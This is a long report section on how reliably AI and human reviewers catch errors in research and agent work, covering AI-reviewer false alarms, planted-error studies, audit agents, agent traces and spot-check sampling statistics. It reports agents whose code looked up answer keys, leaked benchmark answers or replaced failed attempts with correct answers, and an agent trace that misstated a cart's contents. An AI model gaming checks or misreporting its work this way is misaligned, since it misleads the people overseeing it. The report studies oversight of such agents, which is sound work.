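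For these reasons, the rise from 21% in SPOT to 99% in the CRED test does not measure progress. The rise from 30% to 99% is better evidence of progress, because all those reviewers faced the same kind of test. Running a current model on SPOT would help separate the two explanations, but SPOT's papers date from 2024 and later, so a recent model may have seen the corrections and retractions in its training data.

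### 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

A dispute arose in November 2026 after the entrepreneur Casey Handmer published an AI reviewer's complaints before experts had judged them. He announced that an analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 had found nearly 1,000 major errors in astrophysics papers. He said the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000.

*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) traced how the project arrived at its list of 872 "major errors". The audit of some 50,000 papers was a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism, leftover chatbot text and retractions, and it found very little. Claude examined only 659 papers in detail, starting with the 200 most cited, so the 872 errors came from those papers, an average of 1.3 each.

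Durrett, a computer scientist, asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few of the claimed errors in papers Torrey knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper that simulated how the chemical make-up of galaxies changes with their mass. Claude objected that the simulation agreed with observations only because the paper used different calibrations (methods of converting measurements of light into chemical abundances) for different periods of cosmic history.

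Torrey thought that describing the simulations as matching the observations was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported the description and it was not an error. Claude's proposed correction was barely readable and relied on a single calibration. Astrophysicists generally avoid relying on just one because each has known uncertainties.

This false alarm was hard to dismiss because Claude had reported a debatable wording as an error, and only somebody who knew how the field treats calibrations could tell. A script might have caught the mistake if Claude had invented a passage or misread a number. Durrett complains that the project has so far had people spending time on the AI's errors instead of the AI spending time on people's errors.

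Torrey checked only a few of the 872 complaints, and chose them by familiarity, so we can't use those checks to estimate the precision of the whole list. Some of the complaints may well describe real and important problems, but experts would need to judge a random sample before we could say how many do.

AI reviewers seem to raise fewer false alarms in mathematics. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. One was in a calculation in a 2023 paper co-written by Castillo-Ramirez, who had wondered for some time whether the calculation was correct. Five out of five is encouraging but not conclusive, because a reviewer whose flags are right 60% of the time would get all five right about one time in 13.

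The subject matter probably explains part of the contrast. A mathematician can settle a complaint about a proof by working through the step, whereas how well simulations match observations is a matter of degree. Policy analyses contain both sorts of claim. A reviewer can check which denominator the code used, but deciding whether neighbouring states make a fair comparison takes judgement, so complaints about it will more often be arguable.

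### Reading the paper or running the code

AI reviewers do much better when they can test their complaints. The broadest evidence comes from a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the study in detail. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote papers, mostly about small language models, and reviewed each other's work. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, and its AI referees wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each.

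Those referees saw only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but their treatment of the corrected versions makes that result less impressive.

| | Referees raised the objection | Referees did not |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty draft | 11 | 5 |
| Corrected version | 10 | 6 |

An editor could have learned almost nothing from the objection about whether a paper was the faulty version or the corrected one. The objection was partly justified even for the corrected versions, which still had the weakness but disclosed it openly. But the agent acting as editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one", and that distinction matters to readers. A test that measured only recall would have given the referees 69% and missed this problem. Giving a reviewer both the sound and the faulty version of each paper is a simple way to expose it.

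A guest editor at the journal then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). A person who read only the major criticisms would therefore have missed nearly a quarter of those that overturned a headline conclusion.

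Reading the code was also effective. When the referees ran out of credit, the agent editor read the code behind three submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious mismatch between the code and the claims in each. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

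The editor's warning led another agent to check its own submission and find that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, a result that was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* also found that access to the logs and code made a reviewing model much more accurate. However, conditions in the 936-agent study were favourable, because the agents had deposited their code and data and the experiments were small enough to repeat. A reviewer of a hospital's analysis may not have access to the patients' records.

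Running the code did not help much with interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant result, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by a limit on how often they could query a model, and presented the resulting drop as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Rerunning the code would have reproduced that chart. Many of the agents also ran on the same families of models, about two-thirds of them on Claude, and shared blind spots.

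### How many false alarms are worth reading?

OpenAI had to weigh recall against precision when it built the reviewer in Codex, which reads proposed changes to software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain why they put precision first. People ignore or switch off a tool that wastes their time, and a reviewer that nobody uses catches nothing. They wanted each comment to be worth more than it costs, and express its value as

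P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here P(correct) is the chance that the comment is right, C_saved is the damage avoided by catching the error, C_verification is the effort of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is any further damage from a wrong comment.

The formula also applies to research. Suppose checking a complaint takes 20 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 because somebody starts to change a correct analysis. The minimum precision that makes the complaints worth reading then depends on how much harm a real error would do.

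| Cost of leaving the error in | Lowest precision worth reading |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 86% |
| 5 hours | 10% |
| 50 hours | 1% |

By this calculation, o3's 6.1% precision on SPOT would be too low for a routine report but good enough for an analysis behind an expensive decision. The calculation overrates reviewers that raise many false complaints, though, because it assumes that a person checks the fortieth complaint as carefully as the first.

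Changing a reviewer's instructions can raise its recall but lower its precision, or the reverse. Trębacz and colleagues tried instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many findings as possible, and recall rose as precision fell. A recall or precision figure measured with one set of instructions therefore may not hold for another. They also found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had the whole code repository and could run code than when it saw only the proposed change.

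For an important analysis, it probably makes sense to use both approaches in turn. One reviewer lists everything that might be wrong, and a second, which has the code and data, writes a test for each complaint. A person then reads the complaints that the tests supported and any that a test couldn't settle.

In everyday use at OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This only approximates the share of comments that were correct, since a programmer may make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. It also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

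They also varied how much computation the reviewer could use. With little computation, it still found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, but its recall fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. Reducing the reviewer's computation may therefore weaken the review of an AI-made analysis more than the review of human work.

### When the author has already used the reviewer

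An AI review becomes less informative once authors run the same review before they publish. Many mathematicians now do this, according to Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich (*AI reviews are the new normal*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He compares what a search for counterexamples found in older and newer preprints.

| Result of the search | 656 papers from before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
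|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| A gap in the wording, though the intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim that needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |

The newer papers may really be better because authors corrected what the AI found. The two groups may also differ in subject or length. The last row is based on only two of the newer papers, but the fall from 6.0% is larger than chance would usually produce.

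The same figures would look just as good if authors had removed only the errors that AI reviewers can find. A reader who then runs a similar model on the paper and finds no errors has learned little, because the author probably got the same result.

AI-made research often reaches readers after AI review but before people have fully checked it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of agents work for weeks on problems in optimisation and physical science, with a fresh agent reviewing every result. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. Another review by the same model would be quick, but would probably miss what the earlier reviews missed. A model from a different company may notice something new, but if the two models disagree, someone has to work out which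 is right. For example, a second judge passed twice as many of the *Into the Unknown* papers as the first.

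## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

Reviewers working alone usually miss most of a paper's errors. Researchers have measured this twice by sending manuscripts with planted errors to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, added eight weaknesses to a paper already accepted for publication and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to that number.

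In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors, and trained some of the reviewers in between. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made only a slight difference.

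Reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper found more errors than those who did not. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed that the paper's way of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers may stop looking once they have found enough to reject a paper, but that can't fully explain the errors they miss.

If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 64% of the errors. The real share is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious ones.

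### Teams with and without ChatGPT

The medical reviewers had only the manuscript. People with the code and data can check far more, but they still miss many errors. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven events in 2024 at which 288 researchers, in 103 teams, checked published social science papers. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results, look for coding errors and propose two further tests of the findings. The organisers already knew of some errors in the papers, which they had not made public.

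The teams worked in one of three ways, assigned at random. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were trusted not to read the article, code or data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
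| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Known errors missed | 78% | 82% | 93% |

A major error is one that could in theory affect the claims under test, such as a wrongly built outcome variable. The last row combines the overall average of 85% with the adjusted differences between the groups.

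Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams. Much of that lead came from teams that used Stata, a statistics program that ChatGPT could not run. The results also varied widely within each group, so a few very successful teams may have raised the human-only average. The difference in the share of known errors the two groups missed was small enough to be due to chance.

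Kubota and colleagues say the experiment showed that AI-led teams did especially badly on conceptual errors, in which flawed code mishandles data. That is plausible, since ChatGPT may lack information about which people the study was supposed to include, even if it can interpret the line of code that merges two datasets. But the published breakdown only partly supports this conclusion. Compared with human-only teams, AI-led teams found 0.89 fewer regression errors, such as the wrong control variables or standard errors. They also found 0.41 fewer data preparation errors, but that difference could be due to chance.

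AI-led teams also found 0.65 fewer transcription errors, such as a coefficient of −0.034 printed as 0.034. Spotting a missing minus sign doesn't require understanding the study, so these teams must have had more basic problems as well. In later focus groups, participants described made-up lines of reasoning, long debugging loops and a model that could not handle all the material at once. The AI-led teams' main failing was missing errors; they raised no more false alarms than the other teams.

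The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now far out of date. Claude Code has since answered 93% of the reproduction tasks set by Alizadeh and colleagues, and the best AI reviewers now find nearly all the single errors planted in policy papers. The AI-led column is therefore a poor guide to current agents, and AI-led teams could well come first if the experiment were repeated. The human-only column is probably still more relevant, but participants became co-authors regardless of how well they did, so people with more at stake might look harder.

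### Asking an AI auditor

A person can also use AI to search the records of an analysis rather than to lead the review. Half of the eight reviewers in the DiscoveryAgent experiment by Queen and colleagues searched the records this way. DiscoveryAgent saves a checkpoint of each request, result and version of the code, and an audit agent with read-only access to these files answers the reviewer's questions about what happened.

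Language models proposed 75 ways to misrepresent the work in the paper. The researchers removed duplicates, the easiest changes and those that nobody could reasonably find in an hour, which left 36 planted errors. They randomly divided eight people into two groups of four. One group had the paper and code but no AI tools. The other also had the checkpoints and the audit agent.

| | Paper and code only | With checkpoints and audit agent |
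|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Share of the 36 planted errors found per person | 0.7% | 9.7% |

The paper's two headline ratios come from this table. People with the audit agent found 14 times as many planted errors per person (3.50 against 0.25), and the share of their reported problems that matched a planted error was nine times as high (42.4% against 4.8%). Some of the unmatched problems may have been real errors that the researchers had not planted, so the second ratio does not compare precision.

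Both ratios depend on a single success in the group without the audit agent. If that group had found two planted errors instead of one, the first ratio would have been seven, and if it had found none, no ratio could have been calculated.

An experiment with eight people can show that a large difference probably exists, but not how large it is. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, so even if everyone with the audit agent had found more errors than everyone without it, chance alone would produce a split that clean, in either direction, about once in 35 times. The experiment also can't show whether this audit agent is better than an ordinary coding assistant, because the other group had no AI. In an hour, the people with the audit agent still missed about 90% of the planted errors.

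The audit agent did much better in an automated test. The researchers took 50 claims from each of three agents' reports on classifying stars and had a model corrupt 25 in each set. Some changes inflated a number, while others removed a caveat or described a check that never happened. A second model then used the agent's records to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

They scored the labels with F1, which combines precision and recall:

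F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the auditor flags 25 claims and 24 of them are among the 25 corrupted ones, precision and recall are both 96%, so F1 is also 96%. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a recall of 100% with a precision of 10% gives an F1 of 18%.

On DiscoveryAgent's records, the best auditor had an F1 of 96.5%, but this fell to 26.8% when it had only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have given an F1 of 67%, so the auditor must have left many corrupted claims unflagged when it had only the report. That may have been reasonable caution, because only the label "misrepresented" counted as a detection.

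The auditors did worse on the other two agents' records, which were less well organised. In one report, the corrupted text gave the coverage of a band of starlight as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary file pointed to another file for the true figure. In another report, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. A missing caveat may be particularly hard to find because the report contains no false number to compare with the log.

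The automated test used different data and errors from the human experiment, so the 96.5% and the 9.7% are not directly comparable. But part of the gap may come from how people used the audit agent. It had to judge every claim on a list of 50 in the automated test, whereas in the human experiment it mostly answered the questions people thought to ask. A reviewer could first have an auditor judge every claim, then spend the hour on its doubtful answers.

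A planted misstatement contradicts the records, but an error in the research itself may not. In the genetics study, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from copies of the same gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as paralogs. A report that described this rule accurately would have matched the records. An audit after the run found the rule, but only someone who knows what a paralog is could see that it undermined the conclusion.

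### Following an agent's steps

Reviewers can also read the agent's own account of its work, but a plausible account can mislead them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a running list of its plans, actions and screenshots, called a trace.

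In one study, participants supervised the agent on three everyday tasks and could correct it at any time. One of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers. Ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes produced a wrong answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent had added three items to the cart according to the trace. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained two.

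The participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers then tried three shorter displays on tasks the agent had already finished. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a display organised around the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a reasonable plan is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can plan to check every recipe on a page and then fail to scroll down.

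For the final study, the researchers designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They compared it with the original trace using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

| | Effect of the new display (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| Time to find an error | −0.65 (faster) |
| Accuracy of the final judgement | 0.18 (no meaningful change) |
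| Confidence in the agent when the person missed an error | 0.85 (higher) |

Worryingly, people who missed an error with the new display were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old display. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but a team that adopted such a display because it sped up reviews might not notice that the reviews were no more accurate.

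Some participants also changed their minds about what counted as a correct answer while the agent was working. One noticed an error in the list of appetisers and decided it was acceptable. That may be fine for recipes, but an official who accepts a different definition of turnout halfway through a review is no longer checking the answer to the original question.

### Over-reliance

Over-reliance on automation means accepting a system's output when a reasonable check would have shown it was wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) distinguished two forms of it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, an experiment with a simulated flight task. People with a usually reliable computer aid missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its advice when other instruments showed the advice was wrong. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

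A reviewer with an AI assistant can make both mistakes. The reviewer may overlook the denominator because the assistant didn't mention it, or accept a faulty join because the assistant called it correct. Over-reliance might explain why the AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors than the human-only teams. But among the AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT more found more errors. That difference could be due to chance, though it is the opposite of what we would expect if heavy use were the problem.

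Adding a person to an AI system does not reliably improve its decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and few resembled a review of an analysis. Even so, a person who overrules an AI reviewer's correct complaint could make the final report worse.

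One way to reduce over-reliance on AI is to make people think before they see its answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that did this, for example by asking people to make their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation with the AI's answer did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an organisation that lets reviewers choose their own tools may end up with the least effective ones.

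Making checks easier can also help reviewers catch errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations helped when they made a wrong answer much easier to detect. For an AI-made report, a link to the exact line of code that computed a number is likely to be more useful than a paragraph explaining why the number is right.

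### Requiring approval at three points

A team can also decide in advance where the agent must stop and wait for a person. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested such a workflow for social science, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the reasoning. A person had to approve the research question, the strategy for identifying a causal effect, and then the decision to publish. Prewritten programs prepared the data and ran the statistics. In the comparison version, the model wrote all the code and moved from one stage to the next without approval.

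The main experiment had 100 runs of each version, 25 on each of four datasets. Three experts found critical failures in 72% of the runs without the controls and 16% of those with them. The failures included impossible research questions, bad merges, invented references and conclusions that did not match the estimates.

The title gives human attention more credit than this comparison can support, because the two versions also differed in who wrote the code. Zhu and colleagues did 80 more runs to separate the two changes. The results suggest that each change helps on its own, but 80 runs split among several versions are too few to measure by how much. They also didn't record how long people spent at each approval point or how many errors those people caught or missed, so the result is not a detection rate for human reviewers.

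The 16% also leaves out many weak papers. On the experts' separate rating of causal credibility, 35% of the runs with human approval fell short, against 69% of those without. A person in the controlled version could also refuse to approve a defective run, and the experts then judged the refusal instead of a finished paper. Refusing is a sensible way to keep a bad paper from readers, but it doesn't produce a good analysis. The refusals also meant that the experts could sometimes tell which version they were judging.

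The controls reduced the failure rate most, from 88% to 16%, on a register of people living in north-east China under the Qing dynasty. Zhu and colleagues had predicted a larger benefit on data that was less likely to be in the model's training. The register fits that prediction, since a search for its name on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, returned only two results. The other datasets don't fit it, because the benefit was larger for UK Biobank, with over 18,000 search results, than for a Chinese survey of older adults, with about 5,000.

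### What scientists want to check themselves

Scientists want to check more than the final answer. Ai2, a research institute, interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026. Several said they compare AI-generated answers with the original publications instead of trusting a summary. They worried about confident answers with subtle mistakes and about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.

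According to Ai2, researchers may also need to know which sources the agent left out, whether it followed the method they requested and which files it opened. Knowing which files it opened matters for privacy as much as for accuracy, because an agent could calculate a readmission rate correctly but open confidential patient records without authorisation. A reviewer who checked only the rate would miss this.

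The 17 scientists came from a network that Ai2 had built through an earlier survey, so they may be more interested in AI than most. They also said what they want to check, which doesn't show what errors they would catch. One early-career biologist described limiting their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. Reviewers need those skills too, since a biologist who has never sorted genes into families by hand may not notice the error in a rule that puts every gene whose name starts with "CD" into one family.

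## How much should be spot-checked, and which parts?

People usually check only a small part of what agents produce. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and that staff review about 50 of them. How much such a small sample can show depends on how it is chosen and how often the checker notices an error.

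### The chance of meeting an error

Suppose 5% of the claims in a long report are wrong. A claim drawn at random is sound 95% of the time, two are both sound 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, and so on. In general, if a share p of the items is wrong and a reviewer draws n at random, the chance of meeting at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of items contain errors, 59 is the smallest random sample with at least a 95% chance of including at least one error. Financial auditors use a similar sample size. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% error rate and finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. Two or more errors may make that risk too high. Exactly one error is a matter of judgement, because a sample of 60 from records with a 5% error rate would contain one or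 none about 19% of the time.

| Share of items that are wrong | Checks for a 50% chance of meeting an error | For 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 35 | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses this arithmetic to plan oral examinations in which staff at AI companies explain work that AI helped them produce. If a quarter of the projects would fail, 17 random audits are very likely to include at least one failure. Ruling out rare errors takes far more checks. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, requires 459 clean runs to show with 99% confidence that an error rate is below 1%.

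### What a clean sample shows

If the reviewer checks n items and finds nothing wrong, the error rate may still be above zero. To find the highest plausible rate, we can ask which p would give a clean sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, for samples of more than 30.

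*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes agents that search for studies of human-AI collaboration and combine the results. An auditing agent checked the figures these agents extracted from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. Even if the 30 were a random sample and the auditor missed nothing, the agents could still have extracted a wrong figure from up to about 10% of all the papers they used.

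The rule also assumes the items are independent. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI model write 140 short financial briefs and found no errors, which puts the limit at 2.1%. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, and Lijo calls it generous to treat them as independent. If briefs from the same filings were always right or wrong together, the sample would be equivalent to 20 independent items, and the limit would be about 14%.

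Someone who wants to stop checking an agent altogether can use the rule in reverse. In Lijo's example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error, fixing it takes ten minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking therefore saves time unless fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To show that the rate is that low, someone would have to check 352 drafts on the same kind of task and find no errors.

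### Checkers who miss errors

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of them, and 5% of the claims are wrong, each check has a 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% chance of exposing an error, and a 95% chance of finding at least one takes 99 checks instead of 59. If the reviewer finds no errors in a sample of 60, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/(60 × 0.6), or 8.3%, instead of 5%. At the 29% detection rate of the medical reviewers described earlier, the 59 checks would become 206.

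Usually nobody knows the detection rate, which is the share of errors a reviewer catches. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, explain that one inspector's counts aren't enough to separate the error rate from the detection rate. Finding three errors in 100 claims could mean that 3% are wrong and the reviewer caught them all, or that 30% are wrong and the reviewer missed nine out of ten. To tell which, somebody also has to measure how often the reviewer misses errors.

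A reviewer may also check too little. Lijo gave an AI reviewer financial briefs containing nine figures each, told it what share of briefs contained an error, and let it decide how many figures to look up. When told the true rate, it checked either everything or nothing in 96% of the reviews. When told 3% although the true rate was 30%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief than when told the true rate, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified didn't help much. The person who commissions a review should therefore set the number of checks, particularly if the agent under review has a good reputation.

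### One decisive error among 400 claims

Random sampling is a good way to estimate an error rate but a poor way to find one particular error. Suppose a report contains 400 claims and a single wrong one overturns its conclusion. A random sample of 60 claims has a 15% chance of including it. A reviewer who spots 60% of the errors in the sample will therefore find it only 9% of the time. The reviewer will probably find no errors and could truthfully say that the error rate is low.

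Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, show how this gets worse as reports grow. If a report has n claims, f of them false, and the reviewer checks b at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is

C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. With two false claims and five checks, a report of ten claims passes 22% of the time and a report of 80 passes 88% of the time. Suppose half of all reports are sound and the rest contain two false claims. After a pass, the chance that a report is sound is 82% if it has ten claims and only 53% if it has 80. To keep that chance at 80% or more, the reviewer has to check five claims out of ten but 40 out of 80.

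This and the auditing standard are both right, even though under the standard the number of items has virtually no effect on the sample size unless there are very few items. The auditor is checking whether the error rate is tolerable, while Bańka and Chudziak want a report with no false claims. An agent that pads a report with true but trivial statements lowers the report's error rate without removing any errors. Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on artificial reports assembled from labelled claims, with a checker that was always right, so real reviews will do worse.

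A better plan for the same 60 checks is to work back from the conclusion, list the 20 claims that would change it if they were wrong, and check all of them. The reviewer then uses the other 40 checks on a random sample of the remaining 380 claims.

| | 60 random claims out of 400 | All 20 key claims and 40 random others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the decisive error, perfect reviewer | 15% | 100% |
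| Chance of finding it, reviewer who spots 60% | 9% | 60% |
| Highest plausible error rate if all 60 are clean, perfect reviewer | 5% of all claims | 7.5% of the other 380 |
| The same, reviewer who spots 60% | 8.3% of all claims | 12.5% of the other 380 |

If the review finds no errors, the only remaining doubt about the 20 key claims is whether the reviewer missed something, since all of them were checked. A second, independent check of those 20 would raise the chance of catching the decisive error from 60% to 84%. Among the other 380 claims, as many as 28 or so could still be wrong by the rule of three (25 by an exact calculation), or about 47 with the weaker reviewer. That may be acceptable, because none of those claims should change the conclusion.

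Financial auditors do much the same. The PCAOB has them examine individually any item in which a mistake could be large enough to matter by itself. These items are not part of the sample, so auditors can't use errors in them to estimate errors in the rest. If two of the 40 random claims are wrong, the reviewer can apply that 5% rate to the other 380, estimate 19 errors, and then add any errors found in the key claims.

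The plan fails if the decisive error is in a claim that nobody recognised as important. A whole result can depend on a seemingly routine sentence about how many rows remained after a join. The list should therefore include both the headline figure and the data and processing steps behind it.

### Putting more checks where errors matter

Harold Dodge, an engineer who helped develop acceptance sampling, wrote in 1942 that inspection should increase with the importance of what is being inspected and decrease as earlier inspections show better quality. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a random sample from a batch and then accepts or rejects the whole batch. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, explains that the US military used the method for bullets in the Second World War, since testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

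Targeted checking also leaves fewer errors in the part nobody reads. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the relationship, which in words is

error rate among unchecked items = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors in the checked part) / (1 − share of items checked)

Suppose 20 of the 400 claims are wrong and the reviewer checks 60. A random sample will contain about three of the errors, which leaves 17 among the 340 unchecked claims, still 5%. If the reviewer chooses suspicious claims well and finds eight errors in the 60, the error rate among the unchecked claims falls to 3.5%. But the error rate in those 60 is 13%, well above the 5% for the whole report, so the reviewer still needs to choose some claims at random to estimate the overall rate.

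*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) combined targeted and random checks. A native speaker labelled Slovak web pages. Most came from groups that AI models had flagged as defective, and 40 were drawn at random from the whole collection. The pages were shuffled, with nothing to show how each had been chosen, so the labeller could not go easier on the random ones.

Anyone who samples some groups more heavily than others has to correct for it before reporting an overall error rate. *ES-Trace* (2026) weights each item by the inverse of its group's sampling fraction. In the 400-claim report, each key claim counts once because all 20 were checked, and each of the 40 random claims counts 380/40 = 9.5 times. If four key claims and one random claim are wrong, the raw error rate is 5 out of 60, or 8.3%, but the weighted estimate is 13.5 out of 400, or 3.4%.

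An AI reviewer that has read everything can also flag parts for a person to check. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having a model rate every output and experts rate a planned subsample. Some of that subsample should come from outputs the model approved. If the model passes 360 of 400 claims, and a person finds three errors in a random 60 of those, the 360 probably contain about 18 errors.

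It is less clear whether reviewers should favour errors that are easy to fix. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank answers by multiplying the chance of an error by its impact and by how easy it would be to correct, then dividing by the effort of checking. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. The answers selected for review included about 43 errors that could be corrected directly from the evidence when ranked by risk alone, and 102 under the new ranking.

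That is a gain for a help desk that has to correct as many answers as possible, but it misdirects reviewers of research. In one run, the new ranking covered 56 of 60 altered numbers but none of the 60 answers that stretched a finding beyond its scope, although the researchers had rated those as more harmful. A reviewer who can't repair such a claim can still stop someone from acting on it, so ease of repair should probably count for little when a decision depends on the report.

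### Estimating how many errors remain

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they have both missed. Suppose Ana and Ben check the same report separately. Ana finds 12 errors, Ben finds 10, and six are on both lists. Ben found six of Ana's 12, which suggests that he finds half of all errors. If his 10 are half, there are 20 in total:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

If one reviewer finds 12 errors and another finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. Software engineers borrowed it for inspecting code and documents.

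The estimate assumes that Ana and Ben work independently on the same version and that all errors are equally easy to find, but real errors vary in difficulty. Imagine a report with 10 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each reviewer will find about 11 errors, with about eight in common, and the formula will give a total of about 15. They will think they have missed about one error when they have missed about 16.

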